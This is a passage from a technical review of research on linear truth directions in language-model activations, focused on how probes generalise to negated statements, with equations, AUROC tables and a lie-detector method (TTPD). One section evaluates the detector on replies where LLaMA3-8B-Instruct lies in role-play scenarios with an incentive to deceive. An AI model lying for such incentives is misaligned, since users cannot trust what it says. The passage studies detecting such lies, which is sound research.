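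In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the negated statements raised the effect of the mass-mean direction from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.90 to 0.97 for true ones, according to the 2024 revision. The 2023 version gives these results for LLaMA-13B:

| Training data and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| *cities*, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities*, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
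| *cities*, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities*, mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities*, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| *likely*, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| *likely*, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Training on both datasets gave better results than training on *cities* alone in every comparison. The effect of 1.41 means that LLaMA-13B's average answer changed from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability.

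Marks and Tegmark count the improvement as support for their account, and it is consistent with that account but not especially specific to it. Training on both datasets doubles the number of statements, and a control with twice as many affirmative statements would show how much of the gain comes from negation. The size of the gain is also hard to predict. The mass-mean direction from *cities* should already contain the whole truth component, plus an association part. If the association part had no effect on the model's truth judgements, removing it would make no difference. The increase implies either that the association part interfered with those judgements or that the larger dataset gave a better estimate of the truth component.

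The intervention is also limited because it used only affirmative sentences. It shows that training on "not" improves a direction's effect on sentences without "not", but it did not test whether the same direction would change how the model labels negated ones. Truth and plausibility nearly coincide among affirmative translations, which may be why the mass-mean direction from *likely* had a sizeable effect. Marks and Tegmark describe the effects of the *likely* directions as much smaller than those of the truth directions. This is correct for logistic regression, but with mass-mean probing the *likely* direction had an effect of 0.61 in the false-to-true intervention, not far below the 0.72 for *cities*.

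### What the pictures leave out

PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and these may not separate true statements from false ones. In one dataset of statements about companies, for example, the first two components mostly separated the three sentence templates. The opposed arrows at layer 6 of LLaMA-2-13B therefore show that an association-like feature dominates there, but a truth feature could still exist along a direction with too little variation to appear in the plot.

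Marks and Tegmark partly addressed this problem in LLaMA-13B. They removed the top few components from the activations and trained a new linear probe on the rest, and the probe could barely separate true from false. But they used each dataset's own truth labels, in a layer where true and false statements were already clearly separated. Finding out whether an early layer contains a weak direction that works for both polarities requires training a probe on both in that layer.

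The plots can also misrepresent the angles. A flat plot leaves out any part of an arrow that lies outside its plane, and drawing the two axes at different scales distorts the angles between slanted lines. If the vertical axis is compressed, for example, arrows that are 127 degrees apart can look perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark describe the stages by how they look in the plots, so "perpendicular" is best read as approximate. Because PCA also chooses new axes at every layer, a reader can compare the angle between the two arrows from plot to plot, but not the direction of a single arrow.

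PCA also cannot identify which feature produces the opposed arrows. Association, plausibility and the truth of the un-negated claim would all produce them on these datasets, because all three are high for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

It is also unclear how general the aligned stage is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on affirmative geographic statements in two smaller models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and tested them on negated statements. In the base versions, which had been trained only to predict text, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones. The reported separations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. Like Marks and Tegmark, Laubrock interprets the direction as encoding whether the city and country belong together and ignoring the negation. After supervised fine-tuning,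 in which the models learned to imitate example dialogues, probes trained in the same way reached about 0.69 and 0.98, respectively.

LLaMA-2-13B is also a base model, so the lack of fine-tuning can't by itself explain why the directions align in it but not in the two smaller models. The measurements also differ, because Laubrock asked the models to judge each statement and read the activation after the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt, rather than at the statement's full stop. Probes trained directly on the negated statements reached an AUROC of 1 in both smaller models, so the activations contained information about the statements' truth even though the direction learned from affirmative statements reversed it.

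## The account with two truth directions

Marks and Tegmark compared the truth directions of statements and their negations at several layers of two models. In *Truth is Universal*, released in July 2024 and presented at NeurIPS that year, Bürger and colleagues studied one layer in each of several models and described affirmative and negated statements with a single equation. The equation contains two directions, whose relative lengths determine whether a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly, at random or backwards.

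### One equation for both polarities

The equation approximates the activation of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of the dataset the statement belongs to, such as *neg_cities*. The number $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones, because $p$ is then negative.

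| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation minus $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |

The product $\tau p$ is +1 in both sentences about France and −1 in both sentences about Japan, so it is the truth value of the un-negated claim. Inserting "not" flips both $\tau$ and $p$, which leaves their product unchanged. So $t_P$ tracks the truth of the un-negated claim, while $t_G$ tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

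Bürger and colleagues define $t_P$ by how it separates statements and don't say what the model uses it for. The association between city and country that Marks and Tegmark proposed would separate statements in the same way, and so would the plausibility of the claim.

### Fitting the two directions

The data cover six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated dataset:

| Topic | Affirmative statements |
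|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 1,496 |
| Diverse scientific facts | 561 |
| Home countries of inventors | 406 |
| Spanish words and their English translations | 354 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 186 |
| Classes of animals | 164 |

Most of these sentences come from the earlier studies by Azaria and Mitchell and by Marks and Tegmark. Levinstein and Herrmann had already negated the scientific facts, and Bürger and colleagues added "not" to the statements about inventors, elements and animals. They trained on an equal number of statements from each dataset so that the statements about cities, which outnumber those about animals nine to one, would not dominate the result.

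Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's LLaMA3-8B further trained to follow instructions. They read the activation at each statement's final token in layer 12 and subtracted the average activation for that statement's dataset. They then chose $t_G$ and $t_P$ by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared distances between the real activations and the ones the equation gives.

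This problem has an exact solution, which is especially simple if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity. In that case, $t_G$ is the average of all the centred activations after reversing the sign of those for false statements. $t_P$ is the same average, except that the sign is reversed wherever the un-negated claim is false.

Suppose the centred activations of the four Paris sentences, in the order of the table, are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Flipping the signs of the activations for the two false sentences gives (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, −2), whose average is $t_G = (1, 0)$. Flipping the signs for the two sentences about Japan instead gives (1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose average is $t_P = (0, 2)$.

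The procedure has no settings to tune. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which tries to trace a truth probe's readings to individual features in the model, uses $t_G$ for this reason. With logistic regression, which features received the largest weights depended heavily on the choice of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

### How well the directions separate true from false

The formulas produce two vectors from any labelled data, even random numbers, so the fit alone proves little. Bürger and colleagues therefore learned the directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth, in both its affirmative and its negated form. They repeated this for every topic and averaged over ten random training samples. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct:

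| Direction | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| $t_G$ | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| $t_P$ | close to 1 | close to 0 |

Projecting statements on all the topics and of both polarities together onto $t_G$ gave an AUROC of 0.98. The reversal along $t_P$ is almost complete, so $t_P$ carries as much information about negated statements as about affirmative ones.

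A logistic regression trained on the same centred activations, from both affirmative and negated statements, separated true from false about as well as $t_G$. The two-direction fit has the advantage of also estimating $t_P$, which explains why affirmative data alone are not enough.

The separation was weaker for inventors and probably for scientific facts. Doubtful labels in the inventors data may partly explain the weaker result there. For example, "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S." is labeled true, although the Swedish-born engineer spent most of his career there.

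Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-7B fits the account least well, and they note that a classifier could be much more accurate on it by using $t_P$ as well as $t_G$. All of these results come from one layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues later argued that layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter model reflects a temporary stage in its processing.

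*Social Priors* (2026) later applied the same fit to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It reports that $t_G$, fitted at layer 49, separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 1.0, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones. It also applies this direction to fine-tuned copies of the model, each of which treats one of four descriptions of the world as true and the other three as false. If $t_G$ tracks the truth of the whole sentence, including its negation, then negating the claims should lower the scores for the description a copy accepts and raise the scores for the three it rejects. The scores changed in this way in all 12 testable cases.

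### When an affirmative probe inverts

The equation also shows what a probe learns from affirmative statements alone. With $p = 1$, the average true statement lies at $\mu + t_G + t_P$ and the average false one at $\mu - t_G - t_P$. The arrow from false to true is therefore $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements, with $p = -1$, it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Since doubling a direction doesn't change how it ranks statements, the affirmative and negated truth directions are

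$$t_A = t_G + t_P, \qquad t_N = t_G - t_P$$

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements scores every activation along $t_A$. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by $2\,t_A \cdot t_N$, and

$$t_A \cdot t_N = (t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The cross terms cancel, so the product depends on the lengths of the two directions but not on the angle between them. If $t_P$ is longer, the product is negative and the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones on average. If the lengths are equal, true and false negated statements have the same average score. If $t_G$ is longer, true negated statements score higher on average.

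This formula is derived from Bürger and colleagues' equation, but they state only that $t_A$ is a linear combination of $t_G$ and $t_P$ and that this explains why $t_A$ fails to generalise. The formula is exact only for a mass-mean probe, because the direction found by logistic regression also depends on the other variation in the data.

The next table applies the formula to $t_G = (1, 0)$ and three lengths of $t_P$. The last two columns give the AUROC on negated statements if the activations within each class are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every direction.

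| $t_P$ | $t_A$ | $t_N$ | $t_A \cdot t_N$ | AUROC, standard deviation 1 | AUROC, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The product determines whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, and the spread within the classes determines how far from 0.5 it is. With wide classes, even a $t_P$ twice as long as $t_G$ produces only a partial inversion. This may be another reason Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier inverted only partially on negated facts, although that classifier was a neural network, so the formula applies to it only by analogy. With very narrow classes, the AUROC jumps from near 0 to near 1 as soon as $t_G$ becomes slightly longer than $t_P$, so a gradual change in the lengths can look like a sudden switch.

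On affirmative statements, the average scores differ by $2|t_A|^2$, which is positive in all three cases.

### Comparing the formula with actual models

Bürger and colleagues report that true and false negated statements do not separate along $t_A$ in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. This is the case in the middle row of the table, so $t_G$ and $t_P$ should be about equally long in that layer. The probe therefore loses the distinction between true and false negated statements there, instead of reversing it.

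A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows a clear inversion. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) wrote each fact in all four forms and computed the model's average truth directions. At layer 14 of 28, the cosine of the angle between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$, so the formula predicts an inversion. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The evidence comes from one small model, in a preprint by an independent researcher, but it tests both sides of the formula on the same activations.

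The inversion that Laubrock found in OLMo 2 and Apertus disappeared after fine-tuning, so training can change which case applies. Fine-tuning could have lengthened $t_G$, shortened $t_P$, or done both, and the probe's scores alone are not enough to tell which.

The equation also indicates how many negated statements a training set needs. If a fraction $f$ of the data is affirmative and each polarity is half true, a mass-mean probe learns the direction

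$$f\,t_A + (1-f)\,t_N = t_G + (2f - 1)\,t_P$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels out. In Levinstein and Herrmann's mixed training for the NegFacts test, $f$ was about 0.967, so a mass-mean probe trained on the same mixture would keep 93% of $t_P$ and be nearly identical to one trained without negations.

When $t_P$ is perpendicular to $t_G$ and twice as long, the average scores are in the right order once negated statements make up more than 37.5% of the data, so perfect balance isn't always necessary.

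### Why the model has to compute an exclusive or

A sentence of the kind studied here is true when either its un-negated claim is true or it contains "not", but not both, so its truth is the exclusive or of these two conditions. With each value coded as +1 or −1, the truth of the sentence, $\tau$, is the truth of the claim, $c = \tau p$, multiplied by the polarity, $p$.

As noted earlier, no weighted sum can reproduce this product. An example gives the exact AUROC that a linear probe then reaches. Suppose that a layer stores the claim's truth along one direction $u$ and the polarity along another direction $v$, and has done nothing to combine them, so that the activation is $m + c\,u + p\,v$, where $m$ is a constant. Any linear probe then gives a score of $\alpha c + \beta p$, apart from a constant, where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the probe's direction:

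| Statement | Label | Score | Score if $\alpha = \beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | $\alpha + \beta$ | 2 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | true | $-\alpha - \beta$ | −2 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | false | $-\alpha + \beta$ | 0 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | false | $\alpha - \beta$ | 0 |

The two true sentences have opposite scores, and so do the two false ones. Whenever one true sentence scores higher than a false one, the other true sentence scores lower than the other false one. The AUROC over all four is therefore exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. If a probe ranks the affirmative pair correctly, it must rank the negated pair in the wrong order.

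On a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, 75% accuracy is no evidence that the model has combined the claim with the "not". In the last column, a cut-off at 1 labels three of the four sentences correctly. A comment under the online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that, for exclusive ors in general, a probe that computes an ordinary "or" already gets about 75% right.

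The least-squares fit for this hypothetical layer gives $t_P = u$ and $t_G = 0$. The claim and the polarity don't contribute to $t_G$, however strongly the layer represents them, until a non-linear step combines them. A $t_G$ that separates true from false statements of both polarities on an unseen topic is therefore evidence that the model has performed such a step by that layer.

When $c$ and $p$ are each +1 or −1, their product $cp$ equals $|c + p| - 1$. A simple multilayer perceptron can compute this with only two units, one that outputs $c + p$ when that sum is positive and another that outputs $-(c + p)$ when it is negative. Actual models may compute the product differently.

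Evidence that a model performs a non-linear step does not necessarily show that it uses the result. The online post reported that linear probes could read exclusive ors of unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, including some with no obvious use. One commenter suggested that this could result from interference, where a model computes one feature slightly differently whenever another is present, and the small difference is enough for a probe to recover their exclusive or. Another commenter replied that combining features with an indicator for "not" may be what a model needs to handle negation.

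The lengths of the directions favour the second view for $t_G$. Interference should produce only a short direction, but in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct $t_G$ appears to be about as long as $t_P$. This argument is suggestive at best, because it rests on the failure of $t_A$ in one layer.

The equation also doesn't show the order in which a model computes these quantities. Claim truth, polarity and sentence truth are each the product of the other two, so a model could in principle work out the truth of the sentence first and derive the truth of the claim from it. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for statements and their negations are opposed in an early layer of LLaMA-2-13B and align only later, which is the reason to think that the truth of the claim comes first.

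### The polarity direction is something else

The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ is easy to confuse with the polarity direction $\mathbf{p}$, which separates affirmative from negated statements whether they are true or false. Bürger and colleagues learn $\mathbf{p}$ with a logistic regression that predicts polarity and takes no account of truth. These are the sides on which the four sentences lie along each direction:

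| Statement | Along $t_G$ | Along $t_P$ | Along $\mathbf{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | + | + | + |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | − | − | + |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | − | + | − |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | + | − | − |

The equation has no separate term for the polarity direction, because *cities* and *neg_cities* have different averages $\mu$. The difference between these averages already includes any change that "not" makes to all the statements alike.

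A probe that measured only polarity could not produce an inversion. All the statements in *neg_cities* contain "not", so polarity cannot rank true statements above or below false ones, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The common effect of "not" can shift all the negated scores up or down together, which puts the cut-off in the wrong place. Bürger and colleagues use $\mathbf{p}$ in their lie detector to correct for this shift.

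Poulis and colleagues confusingly call $t_P$ the "polarity direction" and conclude that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. Since their evidence is an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, it is more accurate to say that these probes capture the truth of the un-negated claim.

Vicidomini also calls $t_P$ the "polarity direction" and reports that a method without polarity labels can recover it. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, so that one is true and the other false, and subtracts one sentence's activation from the other's. It then finds the direction that accounts for most of these differences. When the data included affirmative and negated pairs, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$.

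Both sentences in such a pair have the same polarity, so subtracting one from the other cancels the common effect of "not", and the method cannot have found $\mathbf{p}$. By the two-direction equation, the difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative pairs and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If the two directions are perpendicular, the longer one accounts for more of these differences. The leading direction matches $t_P$ because $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ in this model, which agrees with the negative cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ one layer earlier.

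### Choosing between two descriptions of the same plane

The directions $t_A$ and $t_N$ span the same plane as $t_G$ and $t_P$. One could argue that $t_A$ and $t_N$ are the more natural pair. A classifier using them would first classify a statement as affirmative or negated, then score it along the corresponding direction.

Bürger and colleagues prefer $t_G$ and $t_P$ to $t_A$ and $t_N$ because some statements seem to be neither affirmative nor negated. They projected Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", onto the plane. True and false comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, for both "larger" and "smaller". They conclude that the model sometimes treats a statement as neither, which amounts to setting $p$ to 0 in the equation and leaves only the term $\tau\,t_G$. Describing the same statements with $t_A$ and $t_N$ would require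 equal amounts of both, since $t_G$ is half their sum.

The comparisons show that $t_G$ applies more widely than $t_P$, but they don't establish how the model classifies these sentences. $t_P$ comes from a fit to claims about cities, translations, elements and similar subjects. A model could have another direction that reverses between "larger" and "smaller", and projecting the comparisons onto $t_P$ would not reveal it. Marks and Tegmark found such a reversal in LLaMA-13B.

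## Tests of whether two directions are enough

Adding negated statements to the data increased the number of truth directions from one to two, so other kinds of sentence might require more. Bürger and colleagues looked for further directions in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They counted the main directions along which true and false statements differ on average. They also removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and tested how well a probe could still separate true statements from false ones.

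### Counting the main directions

Most of the variation in a model's activations is unrelated to truth, so Bürger and colleagues removed as much of it as they could before running PCA. They subtracted each dataset's average activation, which removes differences in topic and sentence form. Then they averaged the activations of true and false statements separately within each dataset, which gives twelve averages for the affirmative datasets on six topics.

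For affirmative statements alone, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variance in these averages, and the later ones explained much less. With the negated datasets added, the first two components together explained over 60%. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

The two-direction equation predicts this result. It puts the averages at $\pm(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative datasets and $\pm(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones, so the variance along any direction $v$ of length 1 is

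$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(t_G\cdot v + t_P\cdot v)^2 + (t_G\cdot v - t_P\cdot v)^2\right] = (t_G\cdot v)^2 + (t_P\cdot v)^2$$

The first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $t_G$, and the second had 0.97 with $t_P$. Principal components are always perpendicular, so $t_G$ and $t_P$ must be within about 26 degrees of perpendicular. If they are perpendicular, the longer is the first component and the shorter is the second, so the order suggests that $t_G$ is somewhat longer than $t_P$ in this layer.

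The direction from false to true can differ a lot between topics even when the first component explains 60% of the variance. For example, each of the six topics could have an arrow from false to true made up of a part common to all topics and a part of its own, with the topics' own parts equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The first component for affirmative statements would then explain 60% of the variance if each topic's own part were 0.96 times as long as the common part, and the arrows of any two topics would be about 59 degrees apart. Some of the remaining variance is sampling noise, since each average for animal classes comes from only about 82 statements.

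### "And", "or" and German

Bürger and colleagues repeated the count with three more kinds of sentence: pairs of statements joined with "both … and", pairs joined with "either … or", and German translations of the first 50 statements of each dataset and their negations. None of these additions produced a third component that stood out.

For "and" and "or", this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because neither word requires the kind of computation that "not" does. The truth of a compound sentence depends only on how many of its parts are true:

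| True parts | "both … and" | "either … or" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | true | true |

In both columns, every true sentence has more true parts than every false one. A direction that adds up the truth of the parts would therefore reach an AUROC of 1 within each dataset, even in a layer that had not processed "and" or "or", though the two datasets would need different cut-offs. Such a sum cannot separate true statements from false ones in a mixture of affirmative and negated statements.

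### Removing both directions

The other test removes each activation's component in the plane of $t_G$ and $t_P$, then learns a new truth direction from what remains. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, even cities held out from training. It did not work on other topics, whether Bürger and colleagues trained it on affirmative city statements alone or added the negated ones. They conclude that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. For cities, such a feature could be anything that distinguishes correct city–country pairs from incorrect ones but has no counterpart among chemical symbols.

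Conjunctions are an exception. When the training data also included conjunctions about cities, the new direction separated conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. The activations must therefore contain information about compound sentences that is common to several topics and lies outside the plane, possibly a count of the true parts.

Bürger and colleagues consider this extra structure minor because a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements already separates true from false compound sentences well, and adding compound sentences to the training data helps only marginally. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. Two directions seem to be enough to describe how truth interacts with negation across these topics, but they don't capture everything in the activations that correlates with truth.

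### Why number comparisons separate along only one direction

True and false comparisons, of the form "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues explain this by saying that the model treats comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. But comparisons like this one are grammatically affirmative, so if $t_P$ tracked the truth of any un-negated claim, the true ones should score higher along it than the false ones.

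A simpler explanation is that $t_P$ tracks the association between two things, as Marks and Tegmark proposed for the early layers of the LLaMA models. Paris and France are associated in any sentence that mentions both. Fifty-one and sixty-seven have no such association, and whether the comparison is true depends on their order and on the word "larger". An association feature would therefore have nothing to respond to in the comparison, but a feature for the truth of the whole sentence would still work.

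Adding "not" to the comparisons would help decide between the two explanations. If $t_P$ tracks association, true and false statements like "Fifty-one is not larger than sixty-seven" shouldn't separate along it either. If the model instead failed to classify the original comparisons as affirmative, the "not" might lead it to classify the new ones as negated, and these would then separate along $t_P$ in reverse.

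### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues used $t_G$ to build a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They train it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in four steps:

1. Fit $t_G$ by least squares.
2. Fit the polarity direction $\mathbf{p}$, using logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements.
3. Reduce each activation $a$ to two numbers, $a \cdot t_G$ and $a \cdot \mathbf{p}$.
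4. Train a logistic regression on those two numbers to predict truth.

The final classifier labels a statement true when

$$\alpha\,(a\cdot t_G) + \beta\,(a\cdot \mathbf{p}) + \gamma > 0$$

where training sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The middle term moves the cut-off along $t_G$ according to how negated the statement looks. TTPD doesn't use $t_P$.

They compared TTPD with logistic regression on the full activations, mass-mean probing and CCS. One test used topics absent from training. The other used replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave while playing a role, such as a salesperson who needs to sell a faulty washing machine. These are the accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs:

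| Method | Unseen topics | Role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

Logistic regression is slightly better than TTPD on new topics but much worse on the role-played replies. It is also less reliable on number comparisons, scoring 90 ± 15% on "larger" and 92 ± 11% on "smaller", while TTPD scores 98 ± 1% and 99 ± 1%.

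On balanced data, the mass-mean direction is nearly the same as $t_G$, so TTPD differs from mass-mean probing mainly in its correction for polarity. That correction adds 1.7 percentage points on new topics and 3.3 on role-played replies. Most of TTPD's lead over logistic regression must therefore come from $t_G$ itself.

Many of TTPD's errors come from a misplaced cut-off. TTPD sometimes put the cut-off in the wrong place for negated cities and negated Spanish translations, as it did for the roughly 200 city statements it mislabelled despite ranking them perfectly. The reason may be that, in the equation, a statement's score along $t_G$ includes $\mu \cdot t_G$, the contribution of its dataset's average, which is unknown for a topic absent from the training data. The cut-off was also misplaced for the role-played replies. TTPD mislabelled about eight of them, nearly all lies, even though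 lies and honest answers had an AUROC of about 1 along $t_G$. Along the direction from logistic regression, the AUROC was only about 0.86, so in that case the problem was the direction itself.

The sample of lies is small. The scenarios came in 26 pairs, one version with an incentive to lie and one without, and the model answered each version four times. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest answers. The table's figures use only these 104 replies. The ± 1.5 reflects variation between samples of training data. The small number of test replies adds an uncertainty of about 2.4 percentage points, even if we treat them all as independent. TTPD beat mass-mean probing by three or four replies and logistic regression by about fifteen. On the 18 lies that were more ambiguous, TTPD was right only 59% of the time.

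A classifier could also do well here by detecting the incentive to lie instead of the lie. The best check is its accuracy on honest replies to scenarios with such an incentive. TTPD labelled 82% of these replies correctly, but there were only six of them.

### The evidence from Qwen2.5-1.5B

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction ranks negated facts almost completely backwards, while $t_G$ ranks them correctly. Both results come from facts that were not used to fit the directions. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using only affirmative statements, so the choice of layer did not favour a backwards ranking of negated ones.

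The method that recovered $t_P$ without polarity labels doesn't use truth labels either. It finds the direction $v$ that maximizes the sum of $(d \cdot v)^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the two activations in a pair. Squaring removes the sign, so the result doesn't depend on which sentence is labeled true. Writing the pairs still requires knowing the facts.

The leading direction follows whichever of $t_G$ and $t_P$ is longer, so the method doesn't always find $t_P$. It would probably find $t_G$ in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where Bürger and colleagues obtained $t_G$ as the first component.

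The same paper tests whether truth needs more than one direction when polarity doesn't vary. It compares the leading direction of the differences with the first two directions together, and with a logistic regression on the whole activation. CounterFact is a dataset of factual statements with false alternatives, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The figures are AUROCs at layer 16:

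| Material | Leading direction | First two directions | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

A second direction adds almost nothing. The gap between the leading direction and logistic regression shows that the direction with the largest differences isn't the one that best separates true from false. This can happen without any additional truth dimension, because logistic regression also scores each activation along a single direction. Vicidomini instead interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts or when the material is mixed.

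The polarity result is useful but not strong confirmation. Its code is available, and Boaz Nadler, a co-author of *Truth is Universal*, commented on an earlier version of the preprint. But the preprint doesn't state how many facts the polarity test used or give a range of error for the scores. The test covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B, although later parts of the paper extend other measurements to 14 models from six families, all with under four billion parameters. However, the inversion agrees with what Laubrock found in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

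### Probes trained only on negated statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered Azaria and Mitchell's sentences in various ways and trained a new probe on each altered version, to test the model's representations rather than an old probe's ability to generalise. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, negation did not change the AUROC of either linear or non-linear probes, which was at least 0.96 on the original sentences. Haller and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's result comes from a problem with the trained classifier, not the underlying representations.

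This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. When every statement in a dataset contains "not", each statement is true exactly when its un-negated claim is false. A new probe trained on that dataset can therefore score perfectly by learning the truth of the claim with the labels swapped, even if the model has not combined the claim with the "not". The result shows that the truth of either the claim or the whole sentence is easy to read from the activations. Only a single probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements can show that the model represents the truth of the whole sentence.

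Haller and colleagues also gave the model six worked examples, asked it directly whether each statement was correct, and scored it by the probability it gave to that answer. Answering correctly requires taking "not" into account, and the AUROC dropped noticeably on negated statements. This is consistent with the probes having succeeded by reading the claim, although a model can also answer wrongly about something it represents correctly.

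Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) discuss the earlier work on negation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their main experiments compare kinds of truth, such as definitional and ethical, without a separate result for negated statements.

### Other forms of negation

An English sentence can also negate a claim by opening with "It is false that" or by using a negative prefix, as in "Seven is uneven", and it can contain two negations. The datasets of Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann, and Bürger and colleagues all negate English statements with "not" or "n't", and Vicidomini likewise describes negation as inserting "not". Their results therefore don't show whether $t_G$ works for these forms.

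The German translations come closest to a test. One of them, "Feuer braucht keinen Sauerstoff zum Brennen", literally means "Fire needs no oxygen to burn", so the negation is attached to the noun. TTPD's accuracy was only a few percentage points lower on the German statements than on the English ones, but that figure covers both sentences like this one and sentences that use "nicht" ("not").

Double negation would be an especially informative test. "It is not the case that the city of Paris is not in France" has the same truth value as "The city of Paris is in France." A probe that ignored "not" would therefore rank doubly negated sentences correctly, even though it ranks singly negated ones backwards. $t_G$ would rank doubly negated sentences correctly only if the model applied both negations, and would rank them backwards if the model reversed the claim's truth value just once whenever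 a sentence contained any negation.

In "It is false that the city of Paris is in France", the negation comes before both "Paris" and "France", so the model can use it when processing either token, whereas in "The city of Paris is not in France", "not" comes too late to affect the token for "Paris". A model might therefore apply the two kinds of negation to the claim at different layers, and a direction fitted at a single layer could work for one form and fail for the other.

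## A layer-by-layer test in Llama-3.1-8B

Bürger and colleagues fitted their two directions at one layer of each model, and Marks and Tegmark compared a few layers by eye. In April 2026, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi reported probes for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. Their probes for affirmative statements rank negated ones almost perfectly backwards in the early layers and correctly from about the middle of the network. They also measured how the strengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change between the early and middle layers.

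### One probe per layer

Poulis and colleagues used versions of *cities* and *neg_cities* with 1,594 statements each. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression on the final-token activations of 1,116 affirmative statements (70%), none of which contained "not", and kept the other 478 for testing. They then tested each probe on negated statements.

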